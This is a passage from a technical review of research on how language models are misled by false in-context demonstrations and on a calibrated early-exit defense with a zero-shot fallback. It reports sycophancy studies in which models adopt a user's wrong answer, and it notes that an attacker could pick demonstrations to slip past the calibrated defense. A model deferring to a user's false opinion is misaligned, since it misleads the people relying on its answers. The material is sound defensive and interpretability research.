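|---|---|---|---|
| onion: sport | yes | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| tennis: animal | no | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| cow: plant/vegetable | no | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| spinach: sport | yes | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| rugby: animal | no | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| goat: plant/vegetable | no | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Head A scores $0.65 - \tfrac12 \times 0.10 = 0.60$. Head B scores $0.30 - \tfrac12 \times 0.60 = 0$, because it attends to all labels equally. If head A also raises the probability of "sport", it is a false induction head.

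In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, these scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. For GPT-NeoX this is only a correlation, and removing its late heads brought no improvement, which is evidence against a causal link.

### Removing five heads

To test causation in GPT-J, Halawi and colleagues chose the five heads with the highest scores on the toy task, about 1% of the model's heads, and set their outputs to zero. On the fourteen real datasets, this narrowed the gap for permuted labels by an average of 38.9% and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. Because they chose the heads using only the toy task, the result is good evidence that the same heads copy labels across many tasks.

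Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with permuted labels. With random and half-correct labels, removing random heads widened the gap by an average of 19% and 17%, respectively, while removing the chosen heads narrowed it by 31% and 15%.

Individual results differ widely from the averages. On Ethos, a set of hate-speech comments, removing the five heads closed 29% of the gap for permuted labels but lowered accuracy by 6 points with correct labels. The percentages also become unstable when the original gap is small. With random labels on MRPC, a paraphrase task, removing the five chosen heads closed 116% of the gap, and removing five random heads closed 47%.

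Halawi and colleagues also tested whether the heads promote the labels they attend to. They decoded each head's output separately and measured how much more it raised the score of the permuted label than that of the correct one. On the toy task, the difference averaged 6.5 for the five heads, compared with −0.04 (standard deviation 0.41) for 100 sets of five random heads.

These tests are strong evidence that the five heads copy false labels in GPT-J. But more than 60% of the gap remains unexplained, and Halawi and colleagues did not repeat the removal of individual heads in their other models. In their abstract, they describe the heads only as "a possible mechanistic cause" of overthinking.

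### What happens when a head is set to zero

Setting a head's output to zero can do more than remove the information it carries. Suppose a head always adds a value between 4 and 6 along some direction, with 4 meaning "negative" and 6 meaning "positive". Replacing its output with the average, 5, removes only the distinction between the two. Replacing it with zero also shifts the stream by 5, when the two meanings differ by only 2, and later layers may never have received such an input during training.

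Halawi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using averages instead of zeros in future work. Their control, which sets random heads to zero, partly addresses the objection because it would cause similar shifts. But heads with strong attention to labels may also have unusually large outputs, so setting them to zero could cause larger shifts than the control does.

The logit lens carries the same risk on a larger scale, but Belrose and colleagues replicated the main finding with the tuned lens, which suggests that this risk does not explain it.

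Replacing head outputs with averages can also mislead, depending on which text the averages come from. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) kept only the heads they had identified as important in Qwen3 4B and replaced the other heads' outputs at the final token with averages. When the averages came from ordinary text, the chosen heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. When they came from prompts that used the same pair of labels, the chosen heads preserved about 60% of the model's preference for the right label, and random heads preserved far less.

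### Why the copying happens late

Halawi and colleagues suggest that the curves diverge at the critical layers because earlier layers do not yet represent whether each demonstration is correct. Gao and Gao's work points to a simpler explanation. They traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers, the process runs as follows:

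1. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty heads copy the class of each demonstration's sentence into the vector of the label that follows it.
2. In layers 22 and 23, two heads write the class of the new sentence into the vector of the final token.
3. In the upper layers, mainly 21 to 29, about ninety *reader heads* compare the new sentence's class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
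4. In layers 30 to 35, other heads and the MLPs turn most of what the readers copied into scores for the possible answers.

To copy labels from demonstrations of the same class, the model must match the input's class to theirs, which it can do only after a good part of the network has computed those classes. An answer based on the meaning of the label words does not require this matching and can appear sooner.

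The readers behave much like false induction heads, but this process doesn't require the model to check whether a label is true. The same heads would copy labels from the demonstrations whether they were correct or false. The prefix-matching score depends on the class of each input, so it is also unaffected by whether the label is right. Stopping before these heads run therefore blocks the copying of correct labels as well as false ones. GPT-J lost only 1.5 points with correct demonstrations, probably because its early layers could already do much of these familiar tasks. With invented labels such as "foo", the early layers could do little of the task on their own.

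Gao and Gao's results also suggest that five heads rarely account for the whole effect. Removing any single reader from Qwen3 4B lowered the correct label's lead, the difference in log-probability between the two labels, by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, which roughly halves the odds of the correct label, while removing twenty random heads made almost no difference.

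Late heads also have opposing effects. About two dozen heads in Qwen3 4B work against the most recent label, and removing them raised the correct label's lead by 1.39 nats. If GPT-NeoX has similar groups of opposing heads, removing all its late attention at once could cancel two real effects and leave accuracy unchanged. This is a guess, but testing each group separately could settle it.

### An error, or a new task?

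A prompt that consistently labels positive reviews "negative" may contain mistakes, or it may define a new task in which "negative" is the right answer. The accuracy figures so far are based on the assumption that the user wants the labels to have their usual meaning.

By contrast, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) treats following swapped labels as an ability, so a perfect learner would score 0% against the original labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trains models on arbitrary labels, which makes them much better at following swapped ones.

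Halawi and colleagues tested whether GPT-J merely learns a relabeling. On the film reviews, they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and again swapped the labels in the demonstrations. If the meaning of the words made no difference, accuracy should have changed across layers in the same way with either pair of labels. Instead, accuracy at intermediate layers rose above chance before falling with the real words but never rose above chance with the letters.

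This is good evidence that the early layers use the meaning of the label words, but weak evidence that the final answer is a mistake. When the labels are letters, only the demonstrations connect "B" with positive reviews, so the original assignment has no advantage at any layer. A model that recognized a positive review, then correctly applied the swap defined in the demonstrations, would also show "positive" at an intermediate layer and "negative" at the end.

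Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) describe this kind of two-step process in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. They gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. Six models from different developers learned to answer 7, at least some of the time. The evidence suggests that in Gemma 2 9B, earlier layers compute the ordinary sum and late attention heads add one.

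With 16 demonstrations, Gemma gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six late heads with those from a prompt with ordinary sums, Gemma gave the ordinary answer every time. This eliminates overthinking if normal arithmetic is the standard, but it also leaves the model unable to do the task in the prompt.

The same six heads also contributed to shifted answers on multiple-choice questions, a letter-shifting cipher, and addition in base 8. The cipher and base-8 addition are legitimate tasks, and Ye and colleagues warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

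Random labels avoid part of this dispute because they contain no consistent rule to learn. GPT-J still lost accuracy with them, and stopping early still helped. But the accuracy gap was only about half as large as with permuted labels, so the largest effects come from the condition that is easiest to interpret as a new task.

Halawi and colleagues defend permuted labels as realistic because people often make the same mistake consistently. An inexperienced programmer might use one wrong function name throughout a file, and the model should not copy it, because the programmer wants working code. But someone practicing a cipher wants the model to follow the examples. The two prompts can have the same structure, so no fixed exit layer can serve both users.

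### Models of different sizes

If larger models follow demonstrations more readily, they may need more protection from false ones. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* found that small models rely mostly on what the label words mean, while the largest can follow swapped labels so closely that their accuracy falls below chance. The GPT-3 models it tested fell only to about chance.

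Gao and Gao measured this change within one family, Qwen3. They ran each prompt with natural labels and again with the two labels swapped, and recorded the lead of the label that fits the demonstrations. Demonstrations and word meaning agree in the natural version and conflict in the swapped one, so the two leads can be written as

$$m_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad m_{\text{swapped}} = R - P,$$

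where $R$ is the influence of the demonstrations and $P$ the influence of word meaning. For the 4B model the leads were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives $R = 2.87$ and $P = 2.52$ (to within rounding).

| Qwen3 base model | Lead, natural labels | Lead, swapped labels | Demonstrations ($R$) | Word meaning ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
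| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The demonstrations and the words' usual meaning both influence larger models more, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster with size. When the demonstrations swap the labels, the smallest model is evenly split between the demonstrated label and the usual one, and the 8B model favors the demonstrated label by almost three to one. Some attention heads in the upper half of each model reduce the influence of word meaning, and their combined effect also grows with size, from 1.7 nats to 4.0. An exit before those heads would probably favor the words' usual meaning, but Gao and Gao did not test one.

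The effect of instruction tuning is less certain. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* reports that instruction tuning weakens a model's ability to follow swapped labels. In Qwen3 4B, Gao and Gao found that it multiplied both influences by about 2.5 and left their ratio almost unchanged. Halawi and colleagues also saw overthinking in their instruction-tuned models. They found no clear relationship between overthinking and model size in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

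Models of moderate size often follow false demonstrations only partly. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Across eight tasks, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 69.5% of the time without demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight whose labels were permuted. On film reviews, 52.6% of its answers matched the permuted labels, close to an even split.

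The paper concludes that such models cannot override the meaning of labels, partly because its "semantic override rate" is exactly zero. The rate doesn't support this conclusion because it would be zero for any model. It counts answers that match both the true label and the permuted one, and those two labels always differ.

Krishna Kumar's results for news topics show a limit to copying. With permuted labels, 56.1% of the model's answers were wrong, and 20.8% of all answers matched the demonstrated label. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong topics, 18.7% would have matched. The eight demonstrations seem to have confused the model more than they taught it the permutation. An early exit might still help in such a case, but it would have little copying to prevent.

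### False rules in recent models

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of error. Its test, FakeContext-Bench, contains 3,500 questions on science, mathematics, computing and history. Each prompt presents a false theory with several worked examples that apply it consistently, and the wording hints that the theory is, for instance, someone's personal idea. The question then asks for the real answer, so a model that follows the examples gets it wrong.

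Li and colleagues count only responses that match either the real answer or the false theory's answer, and report the share that match the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1%, Kimi K3 44.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%. Among Qwen3 base models, the share fell slightly with size, from 27.6% at 0.6B to 24.1% at 14B, while their general ability to learn from examples improved greatly.

Removing the demonstrations from the Qwen3 prompts raised the share of real answers by an average of 29.8 percentage points, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5. Existing training methods that strengthen learning from examples lowered models' scores on this test by up to 15 points. Training on matched prompts, in which the demonstrated rule sometimes applies and sometimes does not, improved both learning from examples and performance on this test. This suggests that a model can learn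 to judge whether a rule applies, whereas stopping at a fixed layer involves no such judgment.

Li and colleagues also searched for the cause inside Qwen3 4B and found late-layer MLP neurons that demonstrations activate and that favor the false answer. Resetting the 50 strongest candidates to the values they have without demonstrations moved the model's preference towards the real answer by only 0.07. The search covered only layers 24 to 35, so it cannot show that the influence begins there.

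This may still be consistent with the attention account. Gao and Gao found that about 40% of the effect of their reader heads reaches the output through late MLPs, so the neurons may be passing on labels that attention heads copied.

Li and colleagues measured only the final answers of the large commercial models. It remains unknown whether the real answer can be read at an intermediate layer of those models, where an early exit could use it.

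### When every label is the same

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a more extreme prompt, in which eight demonstrations all had the label "cat" and the model then had to label a description of a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters had 0% to 12% accuracy, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had balanced labels.

In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens gave the right answer almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but its accuracy had fallen to zero by layer 14. Liu takes this to replicate the pattern in which a model first represents the right answer and then overrides it.

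The pattern looks similar, but the evidence for the first half is weak. Every test item was a dog, so a layer that always ranked "dog" above "cat" would also score 100%. Accuracy also fell with balanced labels, from about 100% to 49%. That drop fits a constant preference for "dog" in the middle layers at least as well as it fits real recognition.

Liu's experiments on attention heads in Pythia 1B also show how much the choice of intervention matters. Setting the heads that most directly promoted "cat" to zero did not restore the right answer, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels. Replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a prompt with correct labels recovered 88% of the lost probability. But this method needs information from a correct prompt, which a deployed system would not have.

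In a further result, four models were given demonstrations with five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", and put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that false induction heads cannot explain this, because no single false label was available to copy. But several heads that each copy whatever labels they attend to could produce the same spread. The result shows that copying does not require a consistent link between class and label, a broader effect than the one Halawi and colleagues described.

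A single correct demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last, but had no effect when placed first.

### When the answer depends on the demonstrations

Early exit helps least when a model can't do the task without demonstrations. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied two such tasks: identifying which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for, and learning the meanings of invented words. Four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models did well on both with correct demonstrations and no better than chance without them.

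A single false demonstration among several correct ones lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by up to 58. On the arithmetic task, when the false demonstration changed Qwen3 4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer matched the false rule 81% of the time.

Trained probes detected both the correct and the false rule in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed no noticeable probability for either rule until the late layers, where both rose together. In GPT-J, the correct rule led at an intermediate layer and then lost its lead, but that did not happen here.

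Jiao and colleagues found attention heads involved in the failure at two depths. Some in the early and middle layers attend too much to particular positions in the prompt, and others in the late layers shift support from the correct rule to the false one. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. Exiting early would avoid only the late heads, and the model would not yet have an answer when it exited.

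## Early exit with a fallback that ignores the context

Exiting early can't correct an answer if the right one never ranks first at an intermediate layer. Wynn and colleagues (ICML 2026) therefore have the system discard the demonstrations or documents and answer from the question alone when no layer is confident enough. A statistical test sets the confidence threshold and provides a guarantee that holds on average over all prompts, but not specifically for misleading ones.

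### The procedure

For a classification task and a 32-layer model, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the whole prompt, including the context.
2. From layer 16 onward, decode each layer and take the highest label probability as its confidence.
3. At the first layer whose confidence reaches the threshold $\lambda$, stop and return that layer's label.
4. If no layer reaches $\lambda$, run the model again without the context and return the zero-shot prediction.

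Wynn and colleagues bar exits from the first half of the layers. Early layers so often give wrong answers with high confidence that, if exits there were allowed, no threshold would let the system exit early and keep its accuracy. They tried three confidence measures (the highest probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and entropy), and the choice did not significantly affect how well the method controlled risk.

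Their classification experiments replace the real labels with unrelated words such as "river" and "stone". The instructions define the code, for example that "river" means world news, and the demonstrations either follow it or permute it. Permuted demonstrations therefore contradict an explicit instruction, so they are more clearly errors than the permuted labels that Halawi and colleagues used.

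### Measuring harm against the zero-shot answer

The *loss* on each prompt is the system's error minus the zero-shot error, where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

| System's answer | Zero-shot answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |
| wrong | right | 1 |
| right | wrong | −1 |

The *risk* $R(\lambda)$ is the average loss over all prompts the system might receive. A risk of 0.05 means that the system is wrong 5 percentage points more often than it would be without context. The fallback always has a loss of zero because it returns the zero-shot prediction. If no layer can reach the threshold, the system always uses the fallback, so the risk is zero.

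The risk also can't exceed the model's zero-shot accuracy, since a loss of 1 requires a correct zero-shot answer. If a model answers only 4% of questions correctly without context, misleading context can't raise the risk above 0.04. A low risk is therefore evidence of protection only if the model often answers correctly without context.

### Learn-then-Test

The true risk of a threshold depends on future prompts, so a designer can't measure it directly and has to estimate it from a *calibration set*, a sample of prompts with known answers. Choosing the threshold that does best on the sample is unreliable, because an unsafe threshold can look safe by chance.

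*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Before looking at the calibration data, the designer fixes a list of candidate thresholds, a limit $\varepsilon$ on the risk, and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$. For each candidate $\lambda_j$, the *null hypothesis* is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning $R(\lambda_j) > \varepsilon$. The designer converts the candidate's average loss on the calibration set into a *p-value*. If the threshold is unsafe, the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, so a small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

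For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple p-value:

$$p = e^{-2n(\varepsilon-\hat R)^2},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss over $n$ calibration examples. The formula applies when $\hat R$ is below $\varepsilon$. Otherwise the p-value is 1.

Testing many thresholds increases the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. If 20 thresholds were all unsafe and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps this chance to at most $\delta$ by comparing each p-value with $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds. *Fixed-sequence testing* instead tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, compares each p-value with the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. It can also start from several points, with $\delta$ divided among them.

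The p-values in this example are invented, and $\delta$ is 0.05.

| Threshold | p-value | Bonferroni (needs 0.0125) | Sequence from 0.95 (needs 0.05) | Starts at 0.95 and 0.80 (needs 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.010 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.90 | 0.030 | fails | passes | fails |
| 0.85 | 0.200 | fails | fails | not tested |
| 0.80 | 0.020 | fails | not tested | passes |

The single sequence never reaches 0.80 because the evidence gets worse at 0.85 and then improves again. The guarantee is valid for every order, but a poor order yields fewer usable thresholds.

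The designer can pick any threshold that passes, usually the lowest, which saves the most computation. If none passes, Wynn and colleagues' system can use the zero-shot prediction for every prompt. The chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability refers to the draw of the calibration set. With $\delta=0.05$, at most one calibration set in twenty would produce an unsafe threshold. This bound requires the calibration prompts and the prompts in use to be independent draws from the same distribution.

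The guarantee holds for any model. With a useless model, the thresholds would normally fail their tests, and the system would ignore the context every time. Because the guarantee comes from the calibration and the fallback, it is not evidence that exiting early helps. A system that always ran every layer and fell back when its final confidence was low could obtain the same guarantee.

### Earlier uses for speed

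Schuster and colleagues had already used Learn-then-Test to calibrate CALM, the text-generation system described earlier. They limited how much worse CALM could be than the full model, which is also its fallback. CALM tests thresholds from high to low, in steps such as 0.05, and runs all its layers if even the highest threshold fails.

CALM offers two kinds of limit. One restricts how much its text may differ from the full model's, which requires no reference answers. The other compares the quality of both texts with a reference, so CALM's text may differ as long as it is not much worse. (Schuster and colleagues use $\delta$ for the limit and $\varepsilon$ for the probability of failure, the reverse of the notation here.)

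In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) extended risk control to early exit in image classification and several other tasks. They recommend a different method that computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold and lowers the threshold while the bound stays under the limit. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, they allowed at most 5 percentage points more error than the full network. With only 100 calibration images, four networks used on average about 46% fewer layers than at full depth. When they repeated CALM's experiments, the method also saved more computation than Learn-then-Test.

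Their method assumes that average performance improves from one exit to the next. This is reasonable for a network processing ordinary images, but false demonstrations can make later layers perform worse. In Wynn and colleagues' setting, risk does not consistently fall as the threshold rises, so they returned to Learn-then-Test, which they describe as the only method that does not need this assumption.

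That is no longer true, because *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends a related method to losses that rise and fall. The method limits the risk averaged over possible calibration sets, which is a weaker guarantee. Its most general version also lets this average exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the calibration set grows. For 1,000 examples and 101 candidate thresholds, the formula gives an excess of about 0.075, which is larger than a limit of 0.05. Learn-then-Test is probably still more useful at that sample size, although Angelopoulos derives tighter results for some special cases.

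### Two ways to handle negative losses

The usual p-values for Learn-then-Test require losses between 0 and 1, but Wynn and colleagues' losses run from −1 to 1. Schuster and colleagues had a similar problem, because an early exit sometimes does better than the full model, which makes the loss negative. They solved it by *clipping*, which replaces every negative loss with zero. Jazbec and colleagues object that clipping ignores these improvements and makes the system exit later than necessary.

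Wynn and colleagues rescale the loss and the limit instead:

$$\ell'=\frac{\ell+1}{2},\qquad \varepsilon'=\frac{\varepsilon+1}{2}.$$

Rescaling changes a limit of 0.05 to 0.525. It changes the average loss in the same way, so the rescaled risk is at most 0.525 exactly when the original risk is at most 0.05.

Suppose that in 1,000 calibration examples, the system corrects 60 wrong zero-shot answers and spoils 40 right ones. The average loss is −0.02, or 0.49 after rescaling, and the plain Hoeffding p-value is

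$$e^{-2\times 1000\times(0.525-0.49)^2}\approx 0.086.$$

With 2,000 examples in the same proportions, it is about 0.007. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the threshold fails with 1,000 examples and passes with 2,000.

Wynn and colleagues use the tighter *Hoeffding-Bentkus* bound, which takes the smaller of two p-values, one of them based on the binomial distribution. It gives about 0.04 and 0.003 here, so 1,000 examples would be enough.

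Clipping would count the 40 spoiled answers and ignore the 60 corrected ones. But rescaling is not always better, as a second invented case shows. Both rows use 1,000 examples, a limit of 0.05 and the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound.

| Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | p-value with clipping | p-value with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 10 | below 0.001 | 0.29 |

In the second case, the system spoils only 1% of answers, but the rescaled test can't certify it. Rescaling halves the distance between the average loss and the limit, and when the context rarely helps, this drawback outweighs the benefits.

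The same effect can cause trouble at very high thresholds, where the system nearly always falls back and its loss is close to zero, or 0.5 after rescaling. Certifying even these harmless thresholds at $\delta=0.05$ takes roughly 1,800 examples. With fewer, a fixed sequence that starts at the highest threshold could stop at its first step and miss lower thresholds with a better average loss.

### Results on nine tasks

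Wynn and colleagues tested four models, including a LayerSkip version of Llama 3 8B, on eight classification tasks, such as judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. They tested a fifth, T5-Large, on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test in which some passages do not contain the answer. In the main experiments, half of the contexts were helpful and half were misleading.

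The measured risk stayed within every limit for every model and task, which confirms that the calibration worked as intended. The result is weaker evidence of protection, because the calibration and test examples came from the same dataset with the same mix of contexts, a case the theorem already covers.

With a limit of 0.05, the system used 53% fewer layers on average than the same system calibrated with clipping, the older method. This figure does not measure the saving over the full model. Under strict limits, clipping also made the system ignore the context entirely more often, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

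The fallback is clearest on SQuAD 2.0, where the misleading passages lack the answer rather than give a false one. The dataset lists no valid answers for these questions, so Wynn and colleagues had GPT-5 write up to five for each. T5-Large therefore got credit for answering from memory, not for noticing that the passage didn't contain the answer.

The system used the fallback, which ignores the passage, for only about 2–3% of the questions with misleading passages, compared with 1–2% of the answerable ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the zero-shot model would have done better on about 20% of the unanswerable questions. If the fallback rate was no more than 3% at that threshold, the fallback was used in at most 15% of the cases where it would have helped.

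Stricter rules made the system fall back too often to be practical. The system discards the passage only if none of the tokens it generates reaches the threshold at any layer, which almost never happened. When Wynn and colleagues made it fall back if any single token failed, it did so on every question for any threshold above zero. With a rule based on the tokens' average confidence, it fell back about 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.1 and 96% at 0.2.

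### How a safe average can hide harm

In a summary for general readers, Wynn and colleagues write that their approach "successfully prevents the AI from being derailed by bad information". The guarantee is much weaker than that, because gains from good context can offset losses from bad context. In this invented example, half of the prompts have correct demonstrations and half have false ones:

| Demonstrations | Zero-shot accuracy | System's accuracy | Average loss |
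|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 75% | −0.15 |
| False | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| All prompts | 60% | 57.5% | 0.025 |

The overall risk of 0.025 is well below a limit of 0.05, so this threshold would pass with enough calibration data. But for people who supply false demonstrations, accuracy is 20 points lower than if the system had ignored the demonstrations.

The system is also worse overall than one that never reads the demonstrations, which would score 60%. Any positive limit allows some overall loss of accuracy. To certify that using the context is worthwhile on average, a designer would have to set the limit at zero or below. A limit of −0.05, which becomes 0.475 after rescaling, would certify a gain of at least 5 points. Clipping can't certify a gain, because it removes every negative loss.

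Clipping rejects the threshold in the table, since the clipped risk is at least 0.10. But it does not guarantee protection from false demonstrations, and Wynn and colleagues found cases where the risk on those prompts exceeded the limit even with clipping. When clipped losses average 0.05 overall and half of the prompts are misleading, the average on the misleading half can be as high as 0.10. If only 5% of prompts are misleading, the system could turn every right answer on them into a wrong one and still meet the limit.

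Wynn and colleagues would like to control the risk for each kind of context separately, but point out that a system in use can't identify which kind it has received. It doesn't need to if one threshold is safe for both. The designer knows which calibration prompts contain false demonstrations, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control several risks at once. For each threshold, the designer computes one p-value for the correct demonstrations and another for the false ones, and uses the larger, so a threshold passes only if it is safe for both groups.

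This would also partly solve the problem of an unknown mix, because if the risk is at most 0.05 for each group, it is at most 0.05 for every mixture of them. But fewer thresholds would pass, so the system would ignore more good context. Wynn and colleagues found that on some tasks, thresholds that kept the gains from correct demonstrations did not control the harm from false ones. On those tasks, a stricter test would reveal this conflict but not resolve it.

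### When the prompts change after calibration

Wynn and colleagues also tested other mixes, from 5% to 90% misleading context, and the risk stayed within the limit. But each calibration set had the same mix as its test set, so the results show that a designer can calibrate for any known mix, not that a threshold remains safe when the mix changes.

In the invented example above, the risk is $0.20q-0.15(1-q)$ if a share $q$ of the demonstrations is false. It exceeds 0.05 once $q$ is above 57%, which is not far from the 50% used for calibration.

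A related experiment suggests that such failures are common. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer multiple-choice questions when unsure. After a moderate change in the mix of question types, standard risk control exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each group removed the violations for two models on one benchmark, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

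If the designer knows the new mix, reweighting the calibration examples can correct for it, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes. If the share of examples with false demonstrations rose from 50% to 90%, each of them would count 1.8 times and each example with correct demonstrations 0.2 times. Large weights make the estimate less precise, so they may require more calibration data. Reweighting can't help with kinds of misleading text missing from the calibration set, so a threshold calibrated on permuted labels provides no guarantee for a document containing a false claim.

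*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) switches to a more cautious threshold when it detects unfamiliar inputs during use. This is harder in Wynn and colleagues' system, because a higher threshold does not always lower the risk. The only setting known to be safe on new prompts is the one that always ignores the context.

Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, continuously adjust exit thresholds without labeled data. This makes the method easy to deploy, but without correct answers for comparison, a system can't directly measure whether the context is making its answers worse.

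### Chosen prompts and mixed prompts

An average over ordinary mistakes is weak evidence about a prompt that an attacker has selected. The attacker could try many sets of demonstrations and keep one that makes layer 16 confident in the wrong label. The system would then exit at once, without using the fallback. The guarantee does not cover such prompts if the calibration set contains none, and if they are rare in the set, they hardly affect the average.

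The fallback also discards good context along with bad, even when seven of eight demonstrations are correct. In the experiments by Jiao and colleagues described above, one false demonstration among several correct ones lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, but without demonstrations the models could only guess. Falling back would lower accuracy on those tasks more than the false demonstration did.

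An early exit does not separate correct from incorrect demonstrations either, because the layers before the exit have already attended to all eight. Wynn and colleagues leave prompts that mix the two kinds to future work.

### The cost of a second pass

The fallback begins only after the first pass has gone through every layer without success. How much the second pass adds depends on the length of the context. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens, of which the instructions and question make up 50, and count each token's passage through one layer as a step:

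| What the 32-layer system does | Steps |
|---|---|
| Exits at layer 20 | 20,000 |
| Runs all layers with the context | 32,000 |
| Runs all layers, then falls back | 33,600 |
| Always ignores the context | 1,600 |

Here, the second pass adds only 5% to the first pass's compute. If the question were as long as the context, the second pass would add 50%. A service could run both passes at the same time to avoid the extra delay, but it would then have to run the zero-shot pass on every prompt.

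### Always ignoring the context

The last row of the table shows the simplest defense, a system that never reads the context. It has zero risk by definition, needs no calibration and can't be misled by demonstrations. In this example it also uses less than a tenth of the computation of an early exit at layer 20. A more complicated system is worth building only if it keeps enough of the benefit of good context.

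On some tasks, even correct demonstrations help little. Wynn and colleagues found that, with the original labels, their models often did at least as well without demonstrations as with correct ones. They attribute this to the models having memorized the datasets during pretraining, so they replaced the labels with unrelated words. The models' general familiarity with tasks like judging reviews could also explain it. In either case, a developer with such a task could simply leave the demonstrations out.

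*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a study of reasoning models, compares every learned stopping rule with a fixed token limit that has passed the same kind of statistical test. A similar evaluation would be useful here, comparing the calibrated system with a fixed exit layer and with the zero-shot model, and reporting accuracy separately for good and bad context.

A fallback that ignores the context is little use when the answer depends on that context, as with a question about a private document, because the model cannot answer from memory. The measured risk would still look low, since it can never exceed the model's zero-shot accuracy, which is low on such questions.

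## Wrong opinions, injected instructions and conflicting documents

Besides false demonstrations, misleading context includes wrong opinions stated by a user, instructions planted in a prompt by an attacker, and retrieved documents that contradict what the model learned in training. Early exit can protect against these only if the right answer is readable at an intermediate layer before the misleading text changes it. In most of the experiments, the misleading text takes effect first, and very few of them tested early exit.

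### A user's wrong opinion

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in seven models with about 7 billion parameters each. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions from MMLU, always naming a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

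To find out where this happens, they decoded every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens and gave each option $x$ a *decision score*:

$$DS(x)=\frac{z_x-z_{\min}}{z_{\max}-z_{\min}},$$

where $z_x$ is the option's logit, and $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest logits among the four options. The leading option scores 1 and the last scores 0.

In the first ten layers, the model favored neither the correct option nor the user's. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct option pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's option pulled ahead if it did. With an opinion in the prompt, the correct option never gained a strong lead, so there was no good layer to stop at. In GPT-J with false demonstrations, by contrast, accuracy rose before it fell.

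The decision score rescales each set of logits to the same range, so logits of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 give the same scores as 2, 4, 6 and 8. This would exaggerate even a small lead for the correct option, so the absence of a lead is fairly convincing, although individual questions can differ from the average.

Wang and colleagues then used *activation patching*, which means copying a vector from one run of a model into another and checking whether the answer changes. Copying from a run without the opinion into a run with it lowered Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse copy raised it to 47%. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last, where the vector determines the output almost by itself. The copy would therefore change the answer no matter where in the network the opinion had entered.

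### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched every layer in turn. They used science questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after the user states an opinion. For each layer, they copied the final token's vector from the run without the opinion and calculated how much of the original answer's lead returned:

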